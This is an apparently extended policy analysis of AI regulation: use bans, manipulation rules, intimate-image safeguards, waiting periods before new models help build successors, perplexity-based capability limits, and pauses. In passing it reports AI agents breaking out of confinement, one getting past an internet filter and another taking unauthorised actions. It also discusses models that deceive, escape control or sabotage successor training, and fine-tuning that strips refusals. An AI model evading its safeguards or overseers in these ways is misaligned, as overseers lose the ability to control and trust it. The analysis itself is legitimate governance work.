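A ban like California's changes who decides, but it doesn't guarantee a better decision, because a manager who reads the file carefully may still trust a bad score. Its narrow scope is a political advantage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a wider bill on automated decisions at work in October 2025, partly because it would have required notices even about harmless software.

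American proposals on nuclear weapons also address the human role in decisions. The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2023 bill, would have barred federal spending on autonomous systems that launch nuclear weapons, or select targets for them, without meaningful human control, but it did not pass in that Congress. The defence authorisation act of December 2024 included a softer version, a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders.

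Congress could enforce a spending ban by examining budgets and the design of the command system. It would not need to evaluate the AI, because the ban would apply however well the system performed. AI is harder to regulate earlier in the process, in the systems that warn of an attack. A president might have only minutes to respond to a warning, and if an AI system classified radar signals as missiles, the president could keep full authority over the launch and still be acting on the AI's output. Deciding whether to allow AI in the warning system, and how far to trust it, would require evidence about its errors.

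### Manipulation and its effects

Enforcing the prohibition on manipulation does require measurement. An authority has to show that a system used subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and that their objective or effect was to materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also show that the techniques led people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that caused or was reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

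Some techniques are easy to identify. The guidelines' example is text flashed in a video too quickly for the conscious mind to notice, which an investigator can find by slowing the video down. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* compares the rule against this with a long-standing ban in broadcast advertising. A chatbot that flatters a lonely customer into buying an expensive loan is harder to classify, because the Commission distinguishes manipulation from "lawful persuasion". According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, provided that the system's objectives and how it works are explained.

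Comparing customers with similar customers is the only direct way to learn what they would otherwise have done. Suppose 12 per cent of 1,000 people take the loan after talking to the flattering chatbot, and 10 per cent of another 1,000 take it after talking to a plain one. The difference is 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.7, so chance could explain it. If the rates were the same with 10,000 people in each group, the margin would fall to about 0.9 and the effect would be clear. One in six of the flattered borrowers would then have declined the loan otherwise, though nobody could tell which ones.

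Online companies routinely run experiments of this kind, so officials who can demand records might find that a company has already run the ones they need. An internal email asking for a design that confuses borrowers would also help, as evidence of the objective. Proof of the effect would then be less important, although the authority would still have to show that significant harm was likely.

The Commission offers another way to limit what must be measured, by interpreting "material distortion" through EU consumer law. Under that law, judges consider how an average consumer would typically react, and according to its preamble they should use their own judgement instead of treating this as a statistical question. Judges can do that fairly well for a misleading price tag, but they have less basis for judgement when a system adapts each conversation to one person, because no average consumer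 sees that same conversation.

DLA Piper also reports that the ban can apply even if nobody at the company intended to deceive. A ban that required intent could miss a chatbot that learned to manipulate people because it was trained to maximise sales. But in such cases there may be no emails showing intent, so evidence of the chatbot's effects becomes more important.

### Intimate images and the adequacy of safeguards

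The December 2026 prohibitions cover realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and child sexual abuse material. The Commission's proposal did not include them. Cuatrecasas traces them to the Council's negotiating position of March 2026, which targeted "nudifier" apps, and to a similar demand from the Parliament.

The ban applies to users who set out to make such an image, even with a model designed for something else, but not to those who produce one by accident. Courts regularly decide questions of purpose, and here they can often do so from the user's written requests to the system.

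For providers, the ban covers systems as well as uses. It applies to any system whose purpose is to make this material, and an app's advertising may be enough to prove that purpose. It also applies to a general image generator if the output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, a user can get it without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. For general image generators, an authority therefore has to judge the safeguards, as the dependence claim implies.

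AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) had argued for roughly this design. The campaign group wanted to protect legitimate depictions of nudity, and thought it would be a mistake to hold providers responsible for every conceivable use. A ban limited to apps built for abuse would have needed less measurement, but a company could have avoided it by selling the same ability under a more innocent description.

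The wording leaves the required level of protection uncertain. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, while the preamble allows measures that match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. If users made a million forbidden requests a day, a generator that refused 99.9 per cent of them would still produce 1,000 illegal images daily. An inspector who made 1,000 such requests would have about a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failures.

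This is still one of the easier safeguards to test because a person can usually tell whether an image breaks the rule, whereas few people can tell whether a chatbot's chemistry advice would work. Tying adequacy to the state of the art also lets the requirement tighten as filters improve, without a new law. The European Union addressed a practical problem with testing by noting that national law may allow testers to generate child abuse material when they check a system's compliance.

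Bans are likely to be harder to apply to models with published weights. Officials will have to decide whether removing a refusal with an hour of cheap training is a "significant technical modification". If it is, the provider is not responsible for the result; otherwise, the provider may have no safeguard that would satisfy the law.

### Enforcement so far

Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the practices in Article 5 are often illegal under older laws too. Those laws provide the clearest examples of penalties. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints (roughly €700,000) for using AI to detect emotions in recorded customer calls. The authority didn't need a specific ban on emotion recognition to do this, and Article 5 would not cover the customers' side of those calls.

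Clearview AI, an American company that scraped billions of photographs from the internet, shows the limits of such penalties. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million in September 2024, but Clearview replied that it had no business in the EU and was not subject to European law. It has been easier to hold accountable in the United States. A lawsuit under Illinois's biometric privacy law and other state laws ended in a $50 million settlement, according to LawAI. Both cases centered on Clearview's collection of the photographs, and no court or agency had to evaluate its software's accuracy.

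The Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, its law for online platforms, in January 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people at users' request. From December it can also use the AI Act. Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission's AI Office will have sole responsibility for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with powers to inspect premises and impose fines. This gives the most technical cases to the officials most likely to have relevant expertise, and leaves most employers, schools and police forces to national authorities.

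American bans face another obstacle because many uses of AI are also speech. LawAI notes that nearly every state now prohibits intimate deepfakes, but federal courts have blocked election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii on the ground that they could suppress parody and satire. The judges objected to how much lawful expression the laws covered, so a perfect detector of AI-generated video would not have changed the rulings.

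### Risks that arise before any use

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a more basic objection. They expect dangerous traits, such as a tendency to deceive people or escape human control, to emerge during training, so a hospital or bank that later used the model could not detect the problem and might be its first victim. Lawmakers would also have to predict which uses will be dangerous, even though a general-purpose model may enable activities nobody has thought of.

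Bans on use can leave developers free to build dangerous capabilities, which is a strong objection to relying on them to prevent catastrophe. The Digital Omnibus states that its new prohibition should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. The same approach to biological weapons would let a developer build a model that could design a pathogen, and punish anyone who used it to design one. Attacking people with a pathogen is already a serious crime, so a ban on using AI to do it would add little.

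Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that law based on uses tends to grow. HB 1709, a bill that Texas considered until March 2025, would have required developers, distributors and business users other than small businesses to prepare risk management plans and impact assessments whenever AI could materially affect access to jobs, insurance, banking, education and similar services. It also counted small choices leading up to a decision as decisions. On their reading, a company might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement, or even to draft the job description with a chatbot. They report that at least a dozen states had considered bills with the same basic framework.

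The cost would have fallen on companies that knew little about how the models worked, and some might have given up on AI. Others would have left the decision to senior managers, which tends to slow the small experiments that help workers find good uses for a new technology. Ball, writing alone, also says that use-based rules easily become burdensome and that even good ones are not enough.

A short list of banned practices avoids most of this burden. An employer that doesn't analyse its workers' emotions has nothing to file under that ban, whereas HB 1709 would have required documents from companies doing nothing wrong. Later events in Texas also support the narrower approach. The legislature dropped HB 1709 and instead passed HB 149, which took effect in January 2026 and prohibits certain practices, including social scoring by government and developing AI with the intent to encourage self-harm.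 Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves accept that some rules on uses may be justified.

A short list of bans can still grow. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reports that the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act did not ban emotion recognition, face scraping, biometric categorisation or individual crime prediction. The list grew from four prohibitions in the proposal to eight in the final Act, and will reach ten in December. That growth is modest compared with HB 1709, and each addition named a specific practice. However, the provision on inadequate safeguards reaches general-purpose image generators that millions of people use lawfully.

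An autonomous agent may also do something forbidden that nobody asked for. For example, an employer might tell an agent to reduce staff turnover, and the agent might start scoring workers' voices on video calls to find out who is unhappy. A ban that requires intent, as HB 149's ban on encouraging self-harm does, would not cover this employer. The EU's ban on making intimate images requires a purpose, so it would not cover an equivalent accident. The manipulation ban is better suited to agents because it can apply on the basis of effects alone, but effects are the hardest thing to prove.

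Legislators could make the employer responsible regardless of its intent, much as California's AB 316 stops defendants in damages suits from blaming an AI system's autonomy. The employer would then have a reason to restrict what the agent can access and to review its logs. Officials could check those precautions fairly easily, but finding the forbidden act would be harder because the employer and the workers might both be unaware of it.

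## Waiting periods before new models help build the next

A waiting period bars a developer from using a new model for AI research until a fixed number of days has passed. During that time, the developer may finish the model, test it and perhaps sell it.

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. A model that is good at writing code and running experiments helps people build the next model sooner, and that model then does the same work faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship on average 8 times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Writing 8 times as much code doesn't mean progress is 8 times faster, but people still have less time to study each model before it influences the next one. A model that secretly had its own aims could also sabotage the research or train its successor to share those aims.

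It is still unclear how serious the danger is. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept that there is evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. They think it is less clear how much this will speed up AI or create severe risks, and they are not certain that the benefits of slowing it down outweigh the drawbacks.

### How long to wait

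The longest of the three proposed delays comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggested barring companies from using a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after it finished training. They had spent less than a week on their proposals and called them tentative.

On 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Under a rule Anthropic announced for itself the same day, the company won't use a model that "advances the frontier" to make future models more capable until 14 days after training it. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) adds that safety and security work is exempt, and that Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps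 as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months. The table shows the newest model its researchers could use under each rule.

| Delay | Newest model available for AI research | Average age of that model |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always the latest | 2 months |
| 14 days | The previous model for two weeks, then the latest | 2.5 months |
| 90 days | The previous model for three months, then the latest for one | 5 months |
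| Nine months | A model three generations old for one month, then one two generations old for three | 11 months |

If the company sped up and finished a model every month, a 90-day delay would keep its researchers about three generations behind, and a nine-month delay about nine. A fixed waiting period therefore becomes stricter as development speeds up, unlike a fixed cap on training compute, which loosens as algorithms improve.

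The delay also limits how often a new model can start helping to build the next one. The limit is 26 times a year with a 14-day wait, about 4 times a year with a 90-day wait, and 4 times in three years with a nine-month wait. Frontier models still take months to build, so Anthropic's rule will hardly slow the company unless development becomes much faster. Amodei defends the rule in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, arguing that even a short delay stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

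A nine-month wait would probably delay progress by less than nine months, because research would continue with older models. If the latest model made research 1.9 times as fast as it would be without AI, and a model from nine months earlier made it 1.5 times as fast, progress that would take a year with the latest model would take about 15 months with the older one. Losing three months to a competitor would still matter, since Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker models to imitate and less valuable algorithms to steal.

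### From a halt to a ceiling on risk

The delay is one of four options that Lifland and colleagues propose. They would start with the simplest and move towards rules that are better but harder to run. They would choose either the compute shares or the delay, but not both.

| Option | Example of the rule | What auditors would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary halt | All computing power goes to serving outside customers | Whether the company is still training or improving models |
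| Compute shares | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety work | How the company divided its computing power, and whether it published the safety work |
| Delay | Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | When training ended, and which work counts as AI research |
| Risk ceiling | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | The probability of a catastrophe |

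An auditor can enforce the halt with the same methods that would enforce a compute cap, without having to judge whether a model is dangerous. Lifland and colleagues regard the halt as a stopgap until the government has a rule that lets training resume.

The compute shares would leave a company at most 5 per cent of its computing power for everything else, including making its models more capable. But a company could label capability research as safety research. It would therefore have to publish all the code and results from the 25 per cent, with limited exceptions, and auditors would check that it had done so instead of judging what counts as safety. If the company used that share to find a better training method, its competitors would get the method too. Publication would make cheating less profitable, but it could also spread dangerous knowledge, and someone would have to decide what qualified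 for an exception.

A minimum share also doesn't limit the absolute amount of research. If a company had computing power equal to a million H100s, the remaining 5 per cent would equal 50,000, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about two months. The company could double its research computing power by doubling its chips. Lifland and colleagues therefore propose that the government measure how capable frontier models are becoming and adjust the shares accordingly. The shares could bind companies without these measurements, but officials would need the measurements to keep the shares at the right level.

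The risk ceiling depends on measuring the risk. A company that ran a 1 per cent risk every month would have about an 11 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a year. An assessor who put the monthly risk at 0.5 per cent would let the company continue, while one who put it at 2 per cent would stop it. Nobody could check either estimate against a record of past catastrophes. Juries would face the same problem under Weil's proposal for punitive damages.

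Even so, Lifland and colleagues think a risk ceiling would be the ideal rule if officials could run it well, because the other three restrict imperfect proxies for risk. Unlike the delay, a ceiling would reward a company for choosing a safer but much less efficient algorithm. They concede that the ceiling is more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government because risk assessment is subjective.

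Lifland and colleagues also believe that the US government could start slowing development with "essentially no further preparation". This may be technically feasible, but the legal authority is doubtful. One commenter on the AI Futures Project blog pointed out that no federal statute mentions compute allocation or capability caps, and estimated that an enforceable rule would take four to six years. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. A statute could shorten the process by setting the length of the waiting period itself, but it would still have to define its terms.

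### OpenAI's limits on capability

OpenAI would limit the models themselves. On 22 November 2026, eight days before Amodei published his plan, its chief scientist proposed common limits. OpenAI's later statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. These limits could change as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had suggested a similar limit on how much frontier capability could grow each year.

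OpenAI would set the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Testers give the model text it has not seen, record the probability p it assigned to each actual next token, and average −ln p over all the tokens. This average is the log-perplexity, and lower is better. A log-perplexity of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37 per cent, and 0.80 means about 45 per cent.

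*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports how the company's models scored on a sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models that scored below 0.80 showed major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*.

A limit based on perplexity would not go out of date in the way a limit on training compute does, because perplexity falls when algorithms improve. Developers can also forecast perplexity fairly well from smaller training runs, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, so they could usually tell in advance whether a planned model would cross the limit.

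But Pachocki himself lists four reservations, quoted in Mint's *Explained*. One is that scores from different companies are hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, with a total loss of 800, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800. Their scores, measured as average loss per token, are 0.80 and 1.00. Testers could fix this by averaging over characters instead, but a company that trained on more code would still do better on a test made of code.

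The score also doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. Someone would therefore have to guess which score is dangerous.

Perplexity also misses improvements made after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their scores. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, scored about the same. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score might not have restricted any of the reasoning models that OpenAI released in between. This is the most damaging of the four reservations because it concerns progress that has already happened.

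Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible score. Progress will appear to slow as models approach it, even though each small improvement may bring a larger jump in ability.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only part to automation. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

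OpenAI's limit differs from a waiting period mainly in that it would hold until developers showed that they could monitor their models well enough, rather than end on a set date. Pachocki's example of a sufficient advance is a successor to the current programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters as noting that Pachocki's essay doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limets* adds that he didn't name a first limit or date.

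A shared limit also needs agreement among competitors. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that American antitrust law may treat an agreement to slow development as an illegal restriction of output. A company can delay its own research without its competitors' agreement, as Anthropic has done.

### What the calendar leaves undecided

Officials have to know when a waiting period starts. Amodei's plan applies to a "significantly more capable" model, in Parekh's summary, so someone must compare the new model with older ones. The AI Futures version avoids this comparison by using the date when training ended, but developers keep training their models after release. If every update restarted the waiting period, a regularly updated model would never become old enough to help build the next one. If updates never restarted it, a company could add new abilities to an old model and keep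 its original date.

Lawmakers could solve this by applying the rule to an exact set of weights. On the day the developer finished those weights, it would give officials a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file. Nine months later, an auditor could recalculate the code to confirm that nobody had changed the weights. However, researchers could not use a repaired version of an old model until that version had completed its own waiting period. They could still get some of the benefit of a newer model by giving the old one better software or more computing time per task.

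Deciding what counts as AI research is harder. A ban would fairly clearly cover using the new model to design training methods, but it is less clear whether it would cover using the model to fix the data centre's software, write practice problems for its successor or grade the successor's answers. Anthropic's exemption for safety work also requires a difficult distinction between safety research and other AI research. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, and it helped make chatbots commercially successful. Lawmakers could exempt only safety work that the company publishes, as in the compute-share option.

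All of this use happens inside the company, and the simplest thing to check is who has access to the new model. If it runs on separate computers that the capability researchers can't reach, auditors can examine permissions and logs instead of classifying every conversation. They would still have to watch the exempt safety staff, who could pass on the model's answers. Embedded evaluators could help, but thezvi complains that companies have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised.

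Willison (2026) quotes a different rule, proposed by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, under which the company with the top-ranked model may not use it for frontier research but everyone else may. This would stop the leader from using its best model to extend its lead. But a company close behind could use the same model to overtake it, and the frontier would advance anyway. The rule would also need an agreed ranking of models. Howard doesn't want to slow AI himself, and proposed the rule as a challenge to companies that say they do.

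A company could obey a waiting period and learn nothing from it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says the question about earlier proposals for a pause was always what anyone would do with the extra time. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of capable agents, but that researchers can learn a great deal from current ones. A law could require particular tests during the delay, and Anthropic's safety exemption lets its staff use the new model for such work. Two weeks is enough to repeat established tests but probably not to develop a new one.

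Another commenter on the AI Futures Project blog worries that a nine-month delay would let capabilities build up without real-world feedback on alignment. Companies could still release new models and learn from customers under the rule, but they would learn less about how a model behaves when it does AI research, which is the behaviour the delay is supposed to make safer.

Slowing the loop has some value even if the company learns nothing, because governments and potential victims also get time to prepare. But after 90 days the developer is free to use the model, even if it is dangerous. Amodei's extension is meant to prevent this, but it makes evaluations necessary again, since the agency needs a reason to extend the wait. As with model approval, much depends on who has the burden of proof. If the wait ends unless the agency finds a danger, evaluations only have to reveal dangerous abilities,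 but if the agency must first be satisfied that the model is safe, the wait could last for years.

The second version also gives officials more power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei doesn't say how to constrain regulators. His objection applies more strongly to an unlimited extension than to a fixed waiting period, which leaves officials little discretion. Congress could, for example, allow a single 90-day extension and require the agency to publish its reasons.

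## Pauses and the conditions for ending them

A waiting period limits what a developer does with its newest model, but a pause stops the developer from training or releasing new models. A government can order a pause without knowing how dangerous the models are, and a developer can comply by stopping that work. Ending a pause is harder because, if it is supposed to last until the work is safe, someone has to decide when that is, and the evaluations may be no better than when the pause began.

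### Why restarting takes more evidence

In the earlier example, 4 of the 20 AI projects were dangerous, so a project picked at random has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. That chance is 33 per cent for a project that fails the weak test and 14 per cent for one that passes. With the good test, the figures are 82 per cent and 2.6 per cent. A pass on either test is therefore not enough to restart a project if the government will accept no more than a 1 per cent chance of danger, although a failure on the good test would be ample reason to stop one.

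The two mistakes also differ in severity. A government can end an unnecessary pause after a month, having lost a month of useful work, but it can't undo a catastrophe that follows a premature restart. This is a reason to require less evidence for stopping than for restarting. Pauses can still do harm, though, since patients may wait longer for a drug and a company may permanently lose customers to a competitor.

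Stopping also takes some measurement, since officials have to define which work must stop and detect whether it continues in secret. Restarting requires a judgement of safety only if the pause depends on one. A pause can instead end on a fixed date, regardless of what anyone knows about the models by then.

### Five exit conditions

| What ends the pause | What someone has to establish | How it can fail |
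|---|---|---|
| A date | Nothing but the date | It lapses although nothing has improved |
| An institution in place | Whether a body has its staff and rules | Industry captures the body, or opponents never let it start |
| A technical finding | Whether a system is safe, or a safeguard works | Nobody can produce the finding, so the pause becomes permanent |
| Expert consensus or public consent | What enough experts or citizens think | Nobody has defined who counts, or how many is enough |
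| The discretion of whoever paused | Nothing | Commercial or political pressure ends it early |

Many pauses combine these conditions, for example by setting a date that officials may extend. Such a pause needs a default for when no one acts, because a deadlocked legislature would end a pause that expires unless extended and indefinitely prolong one that continues unless lifted.

### Two moratoria in biology

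In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents to DNA that could enter *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the work after colleagues worried that the bacteria could spread cancer. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment, those that would give bacteria new toxin genes or resistance to antibiotics and those that would splice in DNA from animal viruses.

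Under the letter's terms, the moratorium could end either when scientists had evaluated the hazards better or when they had adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. The second condition didn't require anyone to know how dangerous the molecules were. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that became stricter as the guessed risk increased. Some experiments would need sealed laboratories, and others would need bacteria weakened so that very few could survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in 1976 set the limit at about one survivor in 100 million. A few kinds of experiment stayed off limits. The NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years, as the work went on and no harm appeared.

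Asilomar is the best precedent for ending a pause while the risk is still unknown, but ending that pause still required a working safeguard. Biologists could test a safeguard by counting the bacteria that survived. Developers can try to confine an AI agent to a sealed computer system, but the agent may look for a way out, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face. The biologists also had less to gain from defying the pause than AI companies do, and many depended on public grants that the NIH could withdraw.

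Critics complained that the scientists had decided for themselves when to resume. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. It appointed a panel of residents, who heard evidence for several months and recommended that the work go ahead with extra precautions. The council agreed in early 1977. Public consent was a workable condition for ending the moratorium because a designated panel had to answer a specific question.

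The second moratorium began in October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories. The US government stopped funding new gain-of-function research, meaning experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The exit condition was institutional, since the pause would end when the government adopted a new policy on such work.

The pause in funding for gain-of-function research lasted three years. Consultants wrote a risk assessment of more than 1,000 pages, but data on laboratory accidents were so poor that the assessment mostly compared the risks of different experiments instead of estimating how likely a pandemic was. In December 2017 the health department adopted a framework under which a panel would review each risky proposal before the department funded it. The pause ended that day, although nobody had found that the research was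 safe. The panel worked largely in private and reviewed only a handful of projects in its first five years. In May 2025 an executive order again suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials wrote another policy.

The gain-of-function pause therefore ended with the scientific question unresolved, and a committee had to answer it one project at a time. The pause also applied only to federally funded research, so privately funded or foreign laboratories could continue.

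### Letters and statements

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The early signatories included more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. No leading developer announced such a pause, and no government imposed one.

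The letter's signatories asked for a pause of at least six months. They also wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, which is a judgement about safety. A reader could therefore take the letter as a request for a short break or for an indefinite halt. Supporters could sign it without choosing between the two, but a law would have to specify which it required.

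The Superintelligence Statement, which the same institute published in October 2025, sets no end date for the ban it proposes. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, along with "strong public buy-in". A government could measure public support with a referendum or a series of polls, although the result would depend on how the question was worded. Scientific consensus is harder to define because many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that want to build superintelligence. Including them would favour those companies, but excluding them would discard much of the expertise.

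Scientific consensus can draw on several kinds of evidence and doesn't depend on a single pass mark that a developer could train for. But it still requires technical tools, because careful scientists would want reliable evaluations before agreeing that superintelligence was safe.

A third letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in July 2026. Its supporters included OpenAI researchers, one of whom, Leo Gao, compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Yet the letter concedes much of the dependence claim. It states that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them, according to Fortune (2026). That statement is about pacing the whole frontier,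 however, and several companies paused some of their own work that summer without waiting for those tools.

### Company pauses in 2026

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it would pause training of more capable models whenever it couldn't meet the safety requirements for them, and would resume once it could. But Anthropic could also rewrite the requirements. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes an early example. In 2023 the company promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, including the warning signs that would call for them, by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without having defined those warning signs in detail. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

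The version that took effect in February 2026 weakened the pause. Anthropic would no longer stop for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. If it did, it would delay until it had a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until the lead was gone. A company two months ahead would therefore pause for about two months at most, however dangerous its model looked. To know when the lead is gone, someone has to measure competitors' progress, which might be no easier than measuring safety, since competitors keep their best models private.

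OpenAI's pauses that summer were a response to a real failure, the Hugging Face break-in, which Altman said had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It had also halted any internal work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, that did not meet stricter controls. No law required OpenAI to get outside approval before restarting.

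On 20 September, about three weeks after the largest run resumed, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. Within days OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and any use of them with software tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. That condition depends on OpenAI's own confidence and includes no test or outside judge. The September incident shows how little an outsider can infer from a company's decision that it is ready. It doesn't prove that the August restart was careless, since a more cautious company might also have missed the weakness. METR's assessment of one of OpenAI's training runs could reveal more about such decisions, but the company still makes them.

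Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, one involving unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, according to Amodei, neither an incident nor a credible fear of one prompted Anthropic's later delay. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees to work on security, alignment and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. It had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and had built restricted computing clusters to make its most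 sensitive models harder to steal.

Anthropic's delay has an end date that the company can extend. According to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027* (2026), Amodei said the company could wait beyond January if it was dissatisfied with its progress on safety and security. Outsiders could check some of this work, for example by testing whether hired attackers can still reach the weights. It is much harder to check, before training begins, whether the next model will share its developer's aims. Because Anthropic lost time in a close race, the delay is better evidence of sincerity than a promise would be, but it is not better evidence that the model will be safe in January.

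Governments use discretion too. Fortune reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. The Trump administration had been restricting and selectively releasing frontier models with few rules and little transparency. So the government could halt two leading models quickly, but a developer in Anthropic's position had no published rule to consult about what would end the restriction.

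### If competitors continue

A company that pauses alone may fall behind without making anyone safer. Axios describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by continuing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both stopped. Suppose two companies each get a payoff of 3 if both pause and 1 if both continue. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each company gains 1 by continuing, whether or not its competitor pauses, so both continue and get 1 instead of 3.

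A fine of more than 1 for continuing would make pausing the better choice for both. A law that binds every domestic developer can therefore solve the problem between them, provided officials catch most violations. Voluntary promises work less well when each depends on the others. According to Sanders's office, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries also paused, and Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Neither promise obliges anyone to go first. If every company adopted Anthropic's rule of pausing only with a significant lead, at most one would pause at any time, and in a close race none would.

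A domestic fine cannot reach foreign developers. Fudan University summarises a proposal for a conditional pause, in which frontier laboratories in several countries would stop together, subject to effective verification. Verifying a halt between rival states is the least developed part of enforcing a compute cap, and it would be just as difficult for a pause. A national pause could still be worthwhile if it used up only part of a country's lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States might gain about six months by pausing alone, which suggests a limit on how long such a pause could last.

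### A jump when the pause ends

Another objection is that a pause on training doesn't stop companies from buying chips or finding better algorithms. In a hypothetical example, each year the chips available for the largest training run multiply by 4 and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so effective compute grows 12-fold. The table compares the first model trained after a pause with the last one trained before it.

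| What the pause stops | Growth in effective compute after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Training large models only | 12 times | 144 times |
| Training and new data-centre capacity | 3 times | 9 times |
| Those, and half the pace of algorithmic progress | 1.7 times | 3 times |

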